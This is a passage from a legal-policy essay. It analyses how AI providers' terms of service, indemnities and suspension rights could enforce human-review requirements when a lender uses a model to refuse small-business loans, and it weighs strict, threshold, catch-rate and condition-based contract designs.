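Providers could remove much of the uncertainty by naming a skipped review as a ground for termination. In a case described by New Jersey Courts, Dunkin' Donuts ended a franchise because the owner had under-reported sales. The state's Supreme Court enforced the contract as written and refused the owner compensation for the lost franchise. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard terms name a skipped review as a ground for termination.

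### How a $4 million claim can exceed a $300,000 cap

The refused applicants could sue Anthropic, but they would need a legal basis for holding the provider responsible, such as discrimination law, and might find it easier to sue the lender. If 1,000 of them sued Anthropic and a court awarded each $4,000, the company would owe $4 million.

Anthropic's terms require the customer to defend Anthropic against outside claims "related to" use that violates the usage policy, and to pay any resulting judgment. The terms limit each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, which for the lender is $300,000, but that limit doesn't apply to indemnities like this one. The lender therefore owes the full $4 million, more than thirteen times its annual fees.

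Anthropic doesn't appear to need proof that the missed review caused the applicants' losses. Suppose the model had slightly favoured applicants from certain postcodes, a bias no reviewer could have noticed in a single file. The claim would still relate to loans the lender refused without the required review. On this reading, a lender that skips the review may have to pay for an error the review would not have caught.

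An exclusion reduces what the lender owes to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the contract. If Anthropic's violation of law accounted for a quarter of the claim, the lender would owe $3 million, still ten times its annual fees. For discrimination claims, Colorado's new law would separately prevent a provider from passing on its own share of the liability.

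OpenAI's indemnity in the May 2025 agreement is broader. It covers outside claims related to the customer's own applications or the model's output, as well as those related to a violation of the agreement. A lender that built its lending software on OpenAI's model could owe the $4 million even if its officers had carefully read every file. Reviewing the files may prevent some claims, but it doesn't free the lender from paying for the rest.

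If the applicants sue only the lender, none of these clauses helps it, and it would pay any damages itself. The liability cap applies between the provider and the customer, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's indemnities for customers mainly cover intellectual property claims.

### What the provider has lost

Unless a third party brought a claim, Anthropic would struggle to win much in arbitration. A party can sue even for a minor breach, but only if the breach caused measurable injury, according to New Jersey Courts. The lender paid every invoice, and the six-second reviews probably led it to use the model more. Anthropic might claim the cost of investigating, perhaps $15,000 if its staff spent 100 hours at $150 an hour.

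Anthropic's more serious loss would be to its reputation, if a newspaper reported that Claude had refused loans to 12,000 small businesses without anyone checking. Anthropic's terms exclude compensation for lost goodwill and lost profits. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows such claims when a customer violates its policies, generally up to the 12-month cap. The cap doesn't apply if the customer was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct, which might describe a manager who knowingly set the six-second quota. OpenAI would still have to prove that it lost business because of this lender.

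This makes suspension much more useful than a damages claim. Open Casebook's *Breach* states, "Self-help is typically vastly cheaper than a lawsuit."

### How the provider would find out

The provider sees what the lender sends to the model and what the model returns. It might notice that nobody reviews the refusals if the lender's instructions tell the model to email applicants directly. But an officer's six-second click happens in the lender's own software after the model has finished, and no record of it needs to go back through the model, so the provider may see the same traffic whether the officer reads every file or none.

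Anthropic therefore depends largely on asking its customers, who must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance with the usage policy. It could ask a lender how long officers spent on each file, how many loan refusals they changed and what permissions their accounts had. A lender that refused a reasonable request would breach the contract even if its reviews fully complied with the policy. The main text of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement contains no similar duty.

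A provider won't question a lender unless it already suspects a problem. Journalists reported the figure of 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna after obtaining internal spreadsheets, and a lender's employees could expose a six-second quota through the press too. Applicants are less likely to reveal the problem, because each sees only one refusal and usually doesn't know which provider's model the lender used.

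The public may not hear about enforcement, because arbitration is usually private and a provider doesn't have to announce that it has suspended a lender. A lack of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that providers tolerate nominal review.

A provider that enforces its usage limits can lose a much larger customer than this lender. President Trump ordered the US government to stop working with Anthropic after a conflict with the Pentagon over limits on the company's technology, according to Telecomlive's *'Any breach of contract could trigger a termination'*. OpenAI, which signed its own Pentagon agreement at the time, said that a breach could lead to termination. The dispute was not about lending, and losing a lender that pays $300,000 a year would be much easier for a provider to accept than losing a government.

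Providers also have less control when they don't supply the model through their own service. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) questions whether using a model is always enough to bind people to its terms, particularly when they reached it through someone else's website. A lender that clicked "I agree" could hardly make this argument, but a bank that bought lending software from another company may never have seen the provider's terms.

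Developers usually can't suspend access to open-weight models, because users can download them and run them on their own computers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that open-weight licences may be hard to enforce, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model. It still expects private companies to comply, since breaking the rules exposes them to legal risk.

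### Whether the provider can ignore the breach and act later

Suppose Anthropic learns about the six-second reviews in March but keeps sending invoices until December. Under its terms, the delay doesn't waive its rights. OpenAI's agreement has a narrower clause, under which waiving one default doesn't waive the next. Each new refusal without proper review is also a new breach, so either company could still act on December's refusals.

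Waiting could still weaken the provider's position. According to New Jersey Courts, a party that chooses to continue after a material breach can no longer use that breach as a reason to stop, although it can still claim compensation. An arbitrator might also doubt that review was vital to the provider if it had ignored the lack of review for nine months.

The greater risk comes from outsiders such as the applicants. If they can show that Anthropic knew nobody was reading their files and kept supplying the recommendations, they have a better argument that Anthropic shares the blame. The lender could then argue that the applicants' claims arise partly from Anthropic's wilful misconduct, which would reduce the indemnity. A provider that learns the reviews are being skipped and does nothing may be worse off than one that never asked, which unfortunately gives providers a reason not to ask.

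### Why the refused applicant can seldom sue on the contract

The plumber has the most to gain from the review clause, but he isn't a party to the contract. American courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant it to benefit him. OpenAI's agreement rules this out by stating that it has no intended third-party beneficiaries.

Anthropic's standard terms contain no such sentence, and the plumber's lawyer could quote the usage policy, which describes the requirements for high-risk uses as "meant to protect individuals". But the lender and Anthropic made the contract to exchange money for software, and probably neither intended to let thousands of loan applicants sue over it. So a court would probably see the plumber as someone who happens to benefit from the contract.

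He would also have to prove that the missed review caused him a loss. If the lender would have refused him even after reading his file, perhaps because the maintenance contract was too short, he lost nothing from the breach.

If the lender's application form had promised the applicant a human decision, he might have a claim like those of the Cigna and UnitedHealth members. Otherwise he must rely on discrimination law, data protection law or a regulator, and only the provider can decide whether to enforce the clause written to protect him.

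### Should every missed review be a breach?

A strict rule suits lending because the harm is hard to see. The lender doesn't learn which refused applicants would have repaid, so a provider that had to prove a wrongful refusal would almost never succeed. But it can prove that nobody opened a file. Each applicant also gets only one decision, so a lender's careful review of other applications doesn't help someone whose file it skipped.

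If every missed review is a breach, even a careful lender will break the contract by accident. Officers who skip one file in a thousand would put the lender in breach twelve times a year. The provider would almost always have grounds to suspend the lender, and might use them in an unrelated dispute, such as one over prices. A strict rule may also lead lenders to put more effort into recording reviews than into reading files. For example, a lender could program the confirmation screen to stay open for ten minutes while the officer does something else.

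The right to suspend causes more of this problem than the word "breach" does. A single missed review with no proven loss would bring almost no compensation and would not justify termination. Calling it a breach mainly entitles the provider to demand an explanation and a correction, which seems reasonable even for an honest mistake.

### Waiting for a pattern or for harm

A provider could instead treat missed reviews as a breach only if they formed a pattern or harmed someone. Under that rule, the twelve accidents would not be a breach, but the six-second quota still would. A pattern is also fairly easy to detect. If a lender skips the review in 5 percent of files, a random sample of 60 files has a 95 percent chance of including at least one skipped review. An auditor with access to document logs could check 60 files in a day or two.

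But with a threshold, the lender knows how many reviews it can skip. If the contract allowed 5 percent, the lender could choose 600 of the 12,000 applicants to go without one. It would be tempted to skip the files that take longest to read, which may belong to people like the plumber, whose income needs explaining.

Harm is a poor test of breach in lending because it would excuse almost every lender, including one that reviewed nothing. It works better in triage, where a hospital can discover that a patient nobody checked was having a heart attack. Even there, the provider could not act until a patient had suffered.

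### Requiring a minimum catch rate

Review is partly meant to correct mistakes, so a contract could require the lender to show that its officers correct them. The lender would mix refusals it knows to be wrong into its ordinary files, and would breach the contract if officers caught fewer than, say, half. An officer who spent ten minutes on each file but agreed with every decision would fail this test, even though she would satisfy a rule that set a minimum time per file.

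The pass mark is hard to set because there is little evidence on how many planted refusals loan officers can catch. Chance also affects the result. With 100 planted refusals and a pass mark of 50, a lender whose officers catch 55 percent on average would fail about 13 percent of the time, and one whose officers catch 45 percent would pass about 18 percent of the time. A contract would need a second test before anyone lost access over a result that close.

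The contract would also need a limit on false reversals. A more basic objection is that review is also meant to make someone accountable to each applicant. A test on prepared files can't measure that, because a lender could get excellent results on it and still have skipped the plumber's file.

Because of these problems, a catch rate is better used as evidence than as the definition of a breach. A lender accused of nominal reviews could use good test results as a strong defense, while one that had never tested its officers would have to rely on its logs.

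### Letting lenders skip review at their own risk

A contract could also let the lender skip the review but withdraw some protection if it did. Review would then be a condition instead of a promise. Section 224 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook, defines a condition as an event that must occur before the other side's duty becomes due.

OpenAI already does something like this for copyright. Under its *Service terms* (2026), the company covers certain intellectual property claims over a model's output, but not if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant safety features. Anthropic likewise indemnifies customers only for use that complies with its terms.

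This approach is attractive because nobody has to monitor 12,000 files. Review becomes an issue only when someone brings a claim, and the lender can spend its money on the files where a mistake would cost the most. The approach also avoids treating a company as in breach of contract over a decision that mainly affects its own risk.

When a lender skips reviews of loan refusals, however, the applicants bear most of the harm. Suppose the provider offered to cover the $4 million claim if the lender had done its reviews. Skipping them saves $89,000 a year, so the lender would expect to save money overall if it thought the chance of such a claim was below about 2.2 percent a year. Since refused applicants rarely sue, many lenders might skip the reviews.

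The provider would also have to offer the protection. Current indemnities for customers cover matters such as copyright, not the fairness of a loan refusal, so losing one would matter little to a lender. The contract would also need to make any condition explicit. In an insurance case reproduced in Open Casebook's *Conditions and Substantial Performance*, the court explained that when it is doubtful whether words create a promise or a condition, courts read them as a promise.

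### Matching the remedy to the failure

There is a stronger case for the strict rule, which treats any missed review as a breach, than for the alternatives, which either make breach depend on harm that nobody can see or let the lender decide whose file to skip. Most objections to the strict rule are to severe remedies, and a provider can answer them by limiting when it may suspend or terminate the lender's access.

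If a lapse was accidental, the provider could require the lender to report it, review the missed files and correct the cause. It could suspend the lender only for repeated lapses, or for a review process that could not work, such as one where the officer has no power to change the result or a quota of six seconds per file. It would terminate the contract if the lender refused to fix the process. The contract could also limit the lender's indemnity to losses that a proper review would probably have prevented, so that one skipped file didn't make the lender liable for every flaw in the model.

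A contract like this would have to state that fixing the breach includes reviewing the applications the lender has already refused. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a tenth of the 12,000 refusals were wrong, and that officers who read every file would catch 30 percent of those and wrongly reverse about 2 percent of the rest. The review would result in loans to 360 people who would repay and about 216 who would default, and it would cost about $90,000 in staff time.

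The lender could avoid that bill by moving to a provider with looser rules, unless its current contract made it pay for leaving. Anthropic's standard terms let a customer leave at any time. So a provider acting alone can stop the lender from using its model this way, but it can't easily make the lender reopen the plumber's file.
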